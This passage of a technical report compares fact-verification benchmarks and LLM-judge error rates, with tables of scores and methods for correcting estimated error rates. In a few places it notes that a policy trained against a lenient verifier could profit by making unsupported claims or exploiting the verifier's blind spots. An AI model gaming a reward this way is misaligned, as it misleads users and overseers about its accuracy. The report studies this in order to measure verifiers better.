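| VitaminC | claims about Wikipedia edits | annotators, who also wrote most claims | 63,054 | 50% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | human raters | 8,000 | 44% |

Because the supported share varies from 10% to 82% and the programs produce scores on different scales, the benchmark uses ROC AUC.

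Three programs scored well above the rest. T5-11B fine-tuned on ANLI averaged 81.5, SummaC-ZS averaged 81.4, and Q², a question-based program, averaged 80.7. The next best was BARTScore, which averaged 72.2. It uses the probability a language model assigns to the text given the source. Plain word overlap averaged 63.8. These averages leave out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC-ZS was trained on VitaminC, which includes some FEVER examples.

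Q² generates questions whose answers are phrases in the text, has a question-answering model answer them from the source, and uses an NLI model to compare the two sets of answers. One summary in the benchmark gives the activist Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 87, while the source gives 92. A question about her age would get different answers from the summary and the source, which would expose the error.

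PAWS is the clearest example of why NLI and question answering do better than similarity measures. Its sentence pairs use nearly the same words, whether or not they mean the same thing. In one pair, one sentence has Tommy Lee producing the tracks and Michael Beinhorn playing drums, and the other swaps the two men. Word overlap scored 51.1 on PAWS, about the same as guessing, while the NLI model scored 86.4 and Q² scored 89.7. On BEGIN, word overlap scored 86.4 and beat the NLI model's 82.6, because supported replies shared far more words with the source than unsupported ones did. The advantage of the more elaborate methods therefore depends on unsupported claims reusing the source's vocabulary, as a claim with one altered detail does.

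A larger model also helped. A smaller T5 model trained on the same ANLI data averaged 76.8, almost five points below the 11-billion-parameter version. But size was not essential, since SummaC-ZS was competitive using a model of only about 60 million parameters by comparing single sentences. Asking questions did not guarantee a good score either, as QuestEval, another question-based program, averaged only 71.4. Q² ran all its steps on T5-11B, which may explain much of the difference between the two.

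The three leading programs often failed on different texts, and averaging their scores raised the AUC to 86.0. When the average was right but at least one program was wrong, two of the three programs were right 85% of the time. All three, even SummaC-ZS, did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens.

Recent tests cover only a small part of TRUE. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) ran a GPT model and a Gemini model on SummEval and on the QAGS set of CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Against the original labels, the GPT model was right on about 86% of the QAGS summaries and 89% of the SummEval summaries, and the Gemini model on about 88% and 87%. Accepting every summary in TRUE's version of SummEval would be right 82% of the time, so the SummEval figures are less impressive than they look. When people re-judged the disputed cases, accuracy rose to between 90% and 96%. Accuracy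 can't be compared directly with the AUC figures from 2022, so these results don't show how much verifiers have improved on TRUE since then.

### AttrEval-GenSearch

In 2023, Yue and colleagues built AttrEval-GenSearch, a small test set of answers with web citations, which TRUE lacks. They wrote new questions in 12 subject areas, sent them to Microsoft's New Bing, and took the first sentence of each answer that came with a reference. If a sentence cited two pages, each page became a separate example. The team itself labelled all 242 examples as attributable, extrapolatory or contradictory.

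GPT-4 matched the human label in 85.1% of cases, averaged over four prompts, although the same paper elsewhere reports an accuracy of 81% to 83%. ChatGPT scored 55.0%, but its score ranged with the wording of the prompt from 45.1% for instructions written for attribution to 61.7% for instructions written for NLI. The best of the smaller models that Yue and colleagues fine-tuned, a Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, scored 75.2%. Its training data came from question answering, fact-checking, NLI and summarization.

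There are reasons to discount GPT-4's lead. New Bing ran on GPT-4, so the same model wrote the claims and judged them, which Yue and colleagues warn could bias the result. With only 242 examples, sampling error alone is about four or five points either way. The average also obscures GPT-4's weakness on contradictory claims, where its F1 was 45.0, compared with 87.3 for attributable claims and 89.6 for extrapolatory ones. On simulated examples, which the team made by altering answers or sources in question-answering datasets, GPT-4 scored only 55.6%, below the 66.0% of a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model.

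### AttributionBench

Li and colleagues combined AttrEval-GenSearch with six other datasets and sampled equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims from each. ExpertQA, Stanford-GenSearch (the data from Liu and colleagues), AttributedQA and LFQA together supply 13,322 training claims and 1,610 test claims. Another 1,686 test claims come from BEGIN, HAGRID and AttrEval-GenSearch, which are not used for training. Results on these out-of-distribution claims indicate whether a fine-tuned verifier generalizes beyond the datasets it was trained on.

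People labelled all seven datasets, but under different conditions. For ExpertQA, 484 specialists in 32 fields wrote questions and then judged the answers to their own. AttributedQA's annotators followed the AIS definition. HAGRID's annotators checked GPT-3.5's answers against Wikipedia passages.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 had no clear advantage in 2024, even when it reasoned before answering. Its macro-F1 averaged 73.3 on the four in-distribution sets and 78.9 on the other three. Google's T5-XXL, the 11-billion-parameter NLI model, scored 72.2 and 80.5. Flan-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than both, with 73.6 and 81.3.

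Fine-tuning raised the best in-distribution average to 78.5 and the best out-of-distribution average to 84.2. Li and colleagues report average gains across models of 9.0 points in-distribution and 4.6 points out-of-distribution. The 4.6 figure is uncertain because their out-of-distribution results for two Flan-T5 models are identical before and after training, which looks like a copying error. The out-of-distribution gains also varied widely between datasets, averaging 9.9 points on BEGIN and 1.0 on HAGRID.

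#### From shares of all claims to false-positive rates

Li and colleagues report false positives and false negatives as shares of all claims, so a reader has to double them to get rates. For example, 544 of HAGRID's 1,088 test claims are unsupported. GPT-4 with reasoning made false positives on 18.5% of the 1,088, or about 201 claims, which is 37% of the unsupported ones. Doubling the 26.3% published for ExpertQA likewise gives the FPR of 53% stated earlier.

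The TPR is 100% minus twice the percentage of false negatives. The table shows the results of both conversions for GPT-4 with reasoning and T5-XXL without fine-tuning.

| Test set | GPT-4: false positives, % of all claims | GPT-4: FPR | GPT-4: TPR | T5-XXL: FPR | T5-XXL: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 26.3 | 53% | 72% | 36% | 45% |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 19.5 | 39% | 83% | 32% | 69% |
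| AttributedQA | 10.0 | 20% | 84% | 16% | 86% |
| LFQA | 14.9 | 30% | 90% | 2% | 64% |
| BEGIN | 18.3 | 37% | 93% | 10% | 83% |
| HAGRID | 18.5 | 37% | 90% | 29% | 86% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 8.0 | 16% | 83% | 5% | 59% |

T5-XXL and GPT-4 have similar macro-F1 averages but very different error rates. T5-XXL had the lower FPR on all seven sets, but it also rejected more supported claims on six of them. On LFQA, it accepted about 2% of unsupported claims, compared with 30% for GPT-4, but rejected more than a third of supported ones. T5-XXL might still be the better choice as a reward on LFQA, because its Youden's J is slightly higher (0.62 against 0.61) and a policy trained with it would gain much less by making unsupported claims.

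However, the LFQA part of the test has only 168 claims, so changing one verdict on an unsupported claim moves the FPR by more than a percentage point.

### LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets with a total of about 13,000 test claims. Two contain news summaries from AggreFact, an earlier collection that pools labels from nine studies. Two more, from TofuEval, contain six language models' summaries of interviews and city council meetings, labeled by linguists. WiCE contains the Wikipedia sentences described earlier. REVEAL contains reasoning steps from language models, which annotators checked against Wikipedia paragraphs. ClaimVerify is the search-engine data from Liu and colleagues, and FactCheck-GPT contains atomic facts extracted from chatbot answers. ExpertQA and LFQA are also in AttributionBench, but LLM-AggreFact uses different selections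 of their claims, with classes of unequal size.

The developers wanted only errors that language models make without being instructed to, so they left out two well-known datasets, HaluEval and SummEdits, in which a model had been prompted to insert errors.

The benchmark's main score is the average of the balanced accuracies on its datasets. The table below gives the original results for four verifiers. The last column gives the results of nimble-v4-max, a decision model from Bespoke Labs that leads the public leaderboard in November 2026. T5-XXL appears in *MiniCheck* as T5-NLI-Mixed.

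| Dataset | Unsupported share | T5-XXL | AlignScore | MiniCheck (770M) | GPT-4 (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 77% | 87.2 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| LFQA | 41% | 61.8 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 89.0 |
| WiCE | 69% | 55.3 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 87.1 |
| TofuEval, meetings | 19% | 55.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 76% | 69.0 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
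| AggreFact, XSum | 49% | 52.3 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| ClaimVerify | 27% | 59.5 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| TofuEval, interviews | 24% | 59.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| AggreFact, CNN | 10% | 54.6 | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| ExpertQA | 20% | 55.6 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Average of the ten | | 61.0 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 78.4 |

In 2024 the small MiniCheck model came within 0.6 points of GPT-4 on average and beat it on four of the ten datasets. GPT-4's clearest lead was eight points, on WiCE. Average scores varied widely among LLM judges, with Google's Gemini-Pro at 66.2, GPT-3.5 at 69.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 74.1, so a verifier's family predicts little about its accuracy. QAFactEval, a question-based program, averaged 66.5.

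#### Why NLI models fell behind

The NLI approach that led on TRUE had the lowest average of any verifier here. Part of the drop comes from the switch from AUC to balanced accuracy. If the scores of supported and unsupported claims followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 81.5 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 74% at the best threshold. T5-XXL reached 61.0% with the threshold at the midpoint and 62.9% with thresholds tuned to each dataset, which is still about eleven points lower. The TRUE result also came from the earlier version of the model, which was trained on ANLI.

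Source length probably explains much of the rest. On REVEAL, where sources average 103 words and claims average 11, T5-XXL did nearly as well as GPT-4. On WiCE, where sources average 1,683 words, T5-XXL did little better than guessing.

LFQA allows a more direct comparison, because Li and colleagues ran what appears to be the same NLI model on claims from the same dataset. Its balanced accuracy was 81% on AttributionBench (the same as its accuracy, because the classes are equal in size) and 61.8% on LLM-AggreFact. AttributionBench supplies evidence averaging 141 words, while LLM-AggreFact supplies documents averaging 380 words, which *MiniCheck* fed to the model in chunks of 350 tokens. GPT-4's score hardly changed, at 80% on one benchmark and 83% on the other. The samples differ, but the NLI model's 19-point gap is too large to be due to chance. An NLI model's score therefore depends partly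 on how its input is prepared.

#### The spread from REVEAL to ExpertQA

Every verifier in the table does well on REVEAL and poorly on ExpertQA. The gap is 28.6 points for both GPT-4 and nimble-v4-max. The 2026 leader has a Youden's J of 0.78 on REVEAL and 0.21 on ExpertQA. If it were used as a reward, a policy writing claims like ExpertQA's would have about a quarter as much incentive to stick to the sources as one writing claims like REVEAL's.

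Source length cannot be the main cause of the low scores on ExpertQA, since its sources average only 506 words. Better models have not helped much, and neither has training on ExpertQA's own labels. In AttributionBench, models could learn from 4,442 ExpertQA claims, but the best macro-F1 was 61.8. Since such different methods all score near 60, the most likely obstacle is in the data, either labels that other readers would dispute or evidence that the specialists saw and the verifiers did not. ExpertQA still counts for a tenth of an average over ten datasets, which lowers every verifier's average by a similar amount.

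### The leaderboard in November 2026

The benchmark's maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, which contains text that language models wrote from retrieved documents. It has 16,371 test claims, more than the other ten combined, and 92% of them are supported. Since the leaderboard score is an average over datasets, RAGTruth counts for one eleventh of it, the same as WiCE, which has 358 claims.

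When LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* announced the change in 2024, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck ranked first, ahead of much larger general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives this version's average as 77.4% and still describes it as the leader, but newer systems have overtaken it. Hobbs and Hinson recorded the six highest published averages on 15 November 2026, all of them from decision models.

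| System | Parameters | Average of eleven | ExpertQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 | 60.4 | 90.5 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 | 59.0 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 | 60.6 | 89.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | undisclosed | 78.7 | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| d1-ultra | undisclosed | 78.5 | 60.2 | 89.2 |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 | 60.1 | 88.9 |

GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, scored 79.51 on the same test, compared with 79.45 for the leader, nimble-v4-max. The difference is not meaningful, because GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval, 78.47 to 80.53, includes the scores of the top five systems in the table. One changed verdict could reverse the order of GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max. The dataset of CNN summaries has only 57 unsupported claims, so a different verdict on one of them moves balanced accuracy on that dataset by 0.88 points and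 the average across all eleven datasets by 0.08, more than the gap between the two systems.

Progress since 2024 has been modest. The leader, nimble-v4-max, averages 78.4 on the ten original datasets, about three points above the January 2024 version of GPT-4. Two thirds of that gain comes from ClaimVerify, WiCE and LFQA, where it leads by six to eight points. On FactCheck-GPT, CNN, REVEAL and ExpertQA, the improvement is 1.2 points or less. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck still beats nimble-v4-max by 2.3 points on CNN, but the set has so few unsupported summaries that this could be luck. GauntletScore does better on that set, with 76.5.

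#### Current frontier models

No current frontier model appears to have a published score on the full test set, and the evidence comes from two samples. Hobbs and Hinson gave an unnamed general-purpose frontier model 2,992 test claims, 272 from each dataset. It averaged 79.6, about the same as the best decision models and GauntletScore, which scored 80.0 on the same claims. The frontier model scored higher than most of the leaders on the CNN summaries (75.0) but, like them, scored low on ExpertQA (60.3). It read each claim once with a single prompt, so another prompt might have produced a higher score. Do Rosario and Atef compared a frontier model with a decision model on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims and found no significant difference in accuracy, although they made different mistakes.

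Leaderboards for decision models do not fill this gap. According to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the S1MB leaderboard and the Jev Decision Index rank these models on general tasks that do not include judging other models' output. Hobbs and Hinson found that only a few of the Index's 37 tasks involve checking a statement against a document.

Even on LLM-AggreFact, the scores of recent models may be slightly too high, because the test labels are public and a model could have seen them during training. Hobbs and Hinson could not rule this out for the models in their panel. To avoid tuning their own rules to the test, they froze the system beforehand and ran each test claim once. The system scored 80.1 on the development claims they had used to choose its rules and 79.3 on fresh claims, so the rules were only slightly overfitted to the development data.

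### Types of mistake and longer reports

The labels "supported" and "unsupported" do not show what is wrong with a claim. Two verifiers could both reject 75% of the unsupported claims in a dataset, with one missing altered numbers and the other missing claims that have no basis in the source. Their scores would be the same, but a policy trained against each one would learn to exploit them in different ways. Balanced accuracy also averages the true positive rate and the true negative rate, and verifiers with almost equal averages on LLM-AggreFact can differ by around ten points on each rate.

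The claims are also old. AttributionBench includes replies by GPT-2 and answers by GPT-3.5, Alpaca and the search engines of early 2023. AggreFact's summaries come from fine-tuned summarizers that predate today's chatbots. Current models may make fewer obvious errors and more subtle ones, so these scores may overstate how accurately verifiers judge their claims. As far as the dataset descriptions show, the benchmarks contain no claims from models trained to pass an automatic verifier.

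Most of the sources are short compared with the web pages and papers that a research report cites. Only 12% of the test claims in LLM-AggreFact have a source of 800 words or more. In Hobbs and Hinson's results, the decision model they call Reader A scored 80.2 on sources under 200 words and 74.7 on those of at least 800. Different datasets dominate each length band, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. A sentence in a research report may also rest on several long documents. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that the original LLM-AggreFact datasets do not require a verifier to combine evidence from separate documents or from widely separated passages.

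## Error rates that an average score conceals

Two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can flag different claims as unsupported, and both can miscount the unsupported claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) measured both problems on LLM-AggreFact's validation claims, splitting RAGTruth into its four original parts for a total of 14 datasets. It tested five verifiers: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck (MiniCheck 7B), the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa, which is AlignScore trained further on MiniCheck's synthetic examples.

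MiniCheck 7B and GPT-4-turbo, which led the leaderboard at the time, are the most useful pair to compare. Godbole and Jia report an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% for MiniCheck 7B and 76.2% for GPT-4-turbo. Averaging over the 14 datasets instead gives 76.7% and 76.9%, so the two are practically tied.

### Equal scores, different verdicts

Godbole and Jia compared the verdicts claim by claim, dividing the number of claims that both verifiers rejected by the number that at least one rejected. This measure is strict. If two verifiers each reject 100 claims and 60 of those claims are the same, the ratio is 60/140, or 43%. The ratio was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. Agreement was lower on the nine datasets where less than a quarter of the claims are unsupported than on the other five.

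Some of the disagreement arises because the verifiers reject different numbers of claims. On TofuEval's interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo rejects about 11% of the claims and MiniCheck 7B about 17%, so the ratio could not exceed about 64% even if MiniCheck 7B rejected every claim that GPT-4-turbo did. A developer who reads the rejected claims to find out what a system gets wrong would see a different set of errors with each verifier.

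The error rates differ too. The table is in order of GPT-4-turbo's FPR, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset | GPT-4-turbo: FPR | GPT-4-turbo: TPR | MiniCheck 7B: FPR | MiniCheck 7B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN | 71.2 | 97.8 | 69.5 | 94.0 |
| TofuEval, interviews | 59.3 | 96.3 | 47.5 | 91.6 |
| ExpertQA | 46.9 | 68.5 | 33.2 | 53.2 |
| ClaimVerify | 46.7 | 92.9 | 36.0 | 90.1 |
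| RAGTruth, CNN and Daily Mail | 35.3 | 95.3 | 36.9 | 93.5 |
| RAGTruth, recent news | 33.7 | 94.9 | 42.2 | 94.5 |
| TofuEval, meetings | 29.8 | 92.2 | 36.3 | 90.6 |
| LFQA | 27.2 | 93.1 | 21.4 | 91.8 |
| RAGTruth, MARCO questions | 27.0 | 83.1 | 25.2 | 81.2 |
| WiCE | 25.6 | 85.2 | 13.7 | 84.3 |
| RAGTruth, Yelp data | 23.1 | 92.6 | 17.6 | 80.8 |
| AggreFact, XSum | 21.4 | 72.3 | 25.3 | 71.6 |
| REVEAL | 16.1 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 94.0 |
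| FactCheck-GPT | 14.5 | 74.4 | 9.3 | 64.7 |

On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck 7B have balanced accuracies within a point of each other and a Youden's J of about 0.2, but their error rates differ. GPT-4-turbo accepts 68.5% of supported claims (TPR) and rejects 53.1% of unsupported ones (TNR), while MiniCheck 7B accepts 53.2% and rejects 66.8%. MiniCheck 7B would therefore reward unsupported claims less often. With about 22% of the claims unsupported, GPT-4-turbo rejects 36% of all claims and MiniCheck 7B rejects 51%.

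Verifiers are usually worse at catching unsupported claims than at accepting supported ones. Godbole and Jia count 9 of 14 datasets on which the true negative rate (the share of unsupported claims caught) is more than 10 points below the true positive rate (the share of supported claims accepted). The rates in their appendix show a gap that large on 11 datasets for GPT-4-turbo and 7 for MiniCheck 7B. Both verifiers have a higher true negative rate than true positive rate on XSum and FactCheck-GPT.

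The FPR differs more between datasets than between the two verifiers, so an FPR measured on one kind of text is a poor guide to the FPR on another. MiniCheck 7B accepts 9% of the unsupported claims in FactCheck-GPT and 70% of those in AggreFact's CNN set. The CNN figure is based on only 59 unsupported examples and could be off by about 12 points, but the gap is 61 points. The type of claim may explain much of the gap, since FactCheck-GPT contains atomic facts and each CNN "claim" is a whole summary of about three sentences.

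### Estimating a system's error rate

Developers also use the share of a system's claims that a verifier rejects to estimate how often the system makes unsupported claims. This estimate is correct only if the verifier wrongly accepts as many claims as it wrongly rejects, and balanced accuracy does not show whether it does.

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have similar balanced accuracies on TofuEval's interview summaries (68.5% and 68.8%) but different error rates. About 200 of every 1,000 claims in these summaries are unsupported. GPT-4-turbo accepts 119 of those 200 and rejects 30 supported claims, so it labels 111 claims as unsupported in total. MiniCheck-RoBERTa accepts 75 of the 200 and rejects 201 supported claims, so it labels 326 as unsupported.

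Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a verifier overstates the supported share when the true share is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and understates it when the true share is above that value. On the interview summaries, this threshold is 94% for GPT-4-turbo and 60% for MiniCheck-RoBERTa. The true share is about 80%, so GPT-4-turbo overstates it and MiniCheck-RoBERTa understates it.

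The same verifier can underestimate the unsupported share of one dataset and overestimate that of another. MiniCheck 7B estimates that 63.0% of WiCE is unsupported, slightly below the annotators' 67.0%. For Llama-2-70B's answers to RAGTruth's MARCO questions, it estimates 26.2%, whereas the annotators found 3.6%. On the Yelp texts, MiniCheck 7B's estimates are off by 15 points on average and GPT-4-turbo's by 4, although their balanced accuracies differ by only 3 points.

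Estimates can also vary greatly between systems in one dataset. In one ExpertQA system, GPT-4 answers first and a search then supplies the evidence. In another, GPT-4 reads retrieved passages before answering. Annotators found similar shares of unsupported claims in the two, 22.1% and 20.3%, but MiniCheck 7B's estimates were 74.8% and 18.7%. If its TPR and FPR had been the same for both systems, the estimates would have differed by less than half a point. Either the verifier behaves very differently on the two kinds of evidence, or the annotators applied different standards to them.

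#### From claims to whole responses

Errors in the estimated rate of unsupported output are usually larger when developers judge whole responses instead of individual claims, because a single unsupported claim makes the whole response unsupported. For one summarizer in TofuEval's interview set, annotators found that 19.2% of the claims and 49.0% of the summaries were unsupported. GPT-4-turbo estimated 6.3% and 19.2%, which were too low by 13 and 30 points. MiniCheck-RoBERTa estimated 31.4% and 78.8%, which were too high by 12 and 30 points.

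Probability explains most of this growth. If every summary had three sentences, each with an independent 19.2% chance of being unsupported, 47% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported sentence. At 6.3% per sentence, only 18% would. Overestimates can shrink when nearly every response fails, because no estimate can exceed 100%. For the ExpertQA system that adds its evidence afterwards, MiniCheck 7B overestimated the error rate by 52.7 points for claims and 45.9 points for responses.

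These errors can mislead people about how much systems can still improve on a task. On the interview summaries, annotators found that the best system still makes unsupported claims 18.6% of the time. GPT-4-turbo estimated the lowest rate at 6.3%, which makes the task look much closer to solved. GPT-4-turbo's error may also depend on the size of the models being tested. On RAGTruth's recent news, it overstated the lowest error rate by 7.3 points among models with 7 billion parameters and by 0.8 points among larger ones.

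#### Ranking systems

A verifier that misjudges every system by the same amount would still rank them correctly. To test whether verifiers rank systems correctly, Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems on eight datasets and checked whether the difference in error rate was statistically significant, first with human labels and then with the verifier's verdicts. On average, GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the human labels about whether the difference was significant for 26% of the pairs, and MiniCheck 7B disagreed for 20%. Neither verifier rated a system significantly better when the human labels showed it was significantly worse. MiniCheck-RoBERTa did so once, on the MARCO questions.

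Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, nevertheless argue that balanced accuracy is the best measure for choosing a judge to compare systems. If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for every system, the gap it measures between two systems is the real gap multiplied by Youden's J. At a J of 0.37, roughly that of GPT-4-turbo on the interview summaries, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 3.7 points. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J, so the judge that scores highest on it also preserves the most of the real gap.

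In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy found the best one for ranking systems 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for plain accuracy. However, the simulation gave each judge one fixed pair of error rates, and MiniCheck 7B's results on ExpertQA suggest that real verifiers' error rates vary. Balanced accuracy may therefore not be enough to choose a judge, even if it is the best single metric.

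### Adjusted counts and threshold tuning

Godbole and Jia tested two ways to repair the estimates. The first, adjusted counts, works backwards from the share of claims that the verifier accepts. If b is the true share of supported claims, the accepted share a consists of correctly accepted supported claims and wrongly accepted unsupported ones:

a = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR = FPR + b × (TPR − FPR)

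Solving for b gives:

b = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The unsupported share is 1 − b. In the worked table of 200 claims, the verifier accepts 146, so a is 0.73. The formula then gives b = (0.73 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.80, which matches the table, where 160 of the 200 claims are supported.

Godbole and Jia write the formula for the unsupported share, with "unsupported" as the positive class. Their TPR is therefore this report's TNR, and their FPR is this report's 1 − TPR. The denominator is the same in both versions, because their TPR − FPR equals this report's TNR − (1 − TPR).

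Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any mistake in the inputs, especially when the difference is small. Suppose that 80% of the claims are supported and a developer overestimates the FPR by 10 points:

- For the verifier in the worked table, with a J of 0.60, the formula gives (0.73 − 0.35) / (0.85 − 0.35) = 0.76, which is 4 points too low.
- MiniCheck 7B has a J of 0.20 on ExpertQA and would accept 49.2% of the claims. The formula gives (0.492 − 0.432) / (0.532 − 0.432) = 0.60, which is 20 points too low.

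Sampling error grows in the same way. With 1,000 claims, the accepted share has a standard error of about 1.5 points for both verifiers, which the division increases to 2.3 points for the first and 7.9 for the second.

The second repair is to move the verifier's threshold. Godbole and Jia tried one threshold that made the estimated error rate match the human one on a calibration set, and another that maximized balanced accuracy. They tested all the methods with MiniCheck 7B on RAGTruth, which contains texts from six language models. They calibrated on human-labelled claims from one model and tested on the other five, repeating this for each model. The table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

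| RAGTruth part | No repair | Adjusted counts | Threshold to match error rate | Threshold for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| MARCO questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Adjusting the counts helped on average only for the MARCO questions. The adjustment did worst when it was calibrated on GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where annotators had found only 0.8% of the claims unsupported. The estimates for the other five models were then off by an average of 65.6 points.

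The published figures are consistent with a calibration set containing only six unsupported claims, of which MiniCheck 7B accepted five. Its false positive rate (FPR) on that set would be 83%, compared with 37% on the whole dataset. With an estimated true positive rate (TPR) of 98%, the formula's denominator, TPR − FPR, shrinks to 0.147. MiniCheck 7B accepted 82.1% of Llama-2-7B's claims, so the formula gives (0.821 − 0.833) / 0.147, which is negative. The procedure replaces negative results with zero, which implies that all of Llama-2-7B's claims are unsupported, whereas annotators judged 13.5% of them unsupported.

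More labels would not have solved the whole problem, because the verifier's error rates on Llama-2-7B evidently differ from its average rates. Even with the true and false positive rates for the full dataset, the formula gives Llama-2-7B an error rate of 20%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 17.9%.

Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors. When the two GPT models are excluded as calibration sources, adjusting the counts improves the average estimate in 11 of the remaining 16 cases, but in none of the four recent-news cases.

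Tuning the threshold to match the human error rate was more reliable and improved the average in 23 of 24 cases. This makes the two kinds of mistake cancel out, but doesn't necessarily make individual verdicts more accurate. Such a threshold can therefore give a good estimate of a system's error rate and still be a poor choice for a reward, because a policy receives a reward for each claim separately. Adjusting the counts leaves the individual verdicts unchanged.

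Maximizing balanced accuracy made the estimates worse because balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight even when one is rare. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims are supported, and a stricter threshold rejects another 10% of the unsupported claims and another 4% of the supported ones. Balanced accuracy rises by three points, but the verifier rejects 5 more unsupported claims and 38 more supported ones, which raises the estimated error rate by 4.3 points.

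### Newer corrections for LLM judges

Threshold tuning needs a score, which some LLM judges do not provide, so later work has focused on correcting the counts. The adjusted-count formula is also known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the TPR and FPR. If a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 and accepts 30% of the claims, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled examples, no matter how many verdicts the judge supplies.

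A developer could instead use those human labels to estimate the supported share directly. According to Lee and colleagues, corrected verdicts give a more precise estimate than the labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. When the TPR equals the TNR and the classes are equal in size, their condition requires a J above 0.71, or a balanced accuracy of about 85%. GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck 7B each exceed that figure on only one of the 14 datasets, REVEAL. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers, and none met the condition.

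Prediction-powered inference avoids the division by J. It measures the average gap between human labels and verdicts on a labelled sample, then adds that gap to the share of claims accepted in the full set. In the worked table, the correction is 7 points, the gap between 80% and 73%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method has lower variance than adjusted counts in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, relies less on the verdicts and more on the human labels when the judge is poor.

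Both methods make assumptions about new data. If only half of another system's claims are supported, the verifier in the worked table accepts 55% of all that system's claims. Adding the old correction of 7 points gives an estimate of 62% supported, while adjusted counts give the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer adjusted counts for this reason. But adjusted counts are correct here only because the verifier's TPR and FPR are the same for both systems.

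When those rates change, correcting for them can do more harm than good. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large as a judge to compare the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. The judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Adjusting the counts with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

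The judge in that experiment assessed whether answers were correct, not whether a source supported them, but MiniCheck 7B's results on ExpertQA point to the same problem. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each system and making weaker claims when it is low or varies. In reinforcement learning, labels for an early version of the policy may not describe a later version.

Adjusted counts are much more reliable when J is high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different scientific reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model had a TPR of 0.87 and a TNR of 0.97, for a J of 0.84. The paper then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, assuming that these rates held for all of them.

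Small calibration sets remain a problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rate, TPR and FPR together, restricting TPR and FPR to ranges based on the labelled data. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when verdicts were also grouped by the judge's confidence. But it might not have corrected the RAGTruth estimate. If a verifier catches one of six unsupported claims, the method restricts the FPR to roughly 57–91%, which excludes MiniCheck 7B's actual 37%.

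*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human labels before its software reports corrected results. For adjusted counts, a minimum for each class would be more useful, since a calibration set can contain hundreds of supported claims but too few unsupported ones to estimate the false positive rate (FPR).

If a verifier rejects nothing, no formula can recover the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI transaction agents in which the judge reported no errors. The adjusted error rate for such a batch is zero at most, even if the judge misses most errors, so only human checks can show how many errors there were.

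## How reliable the human labels are

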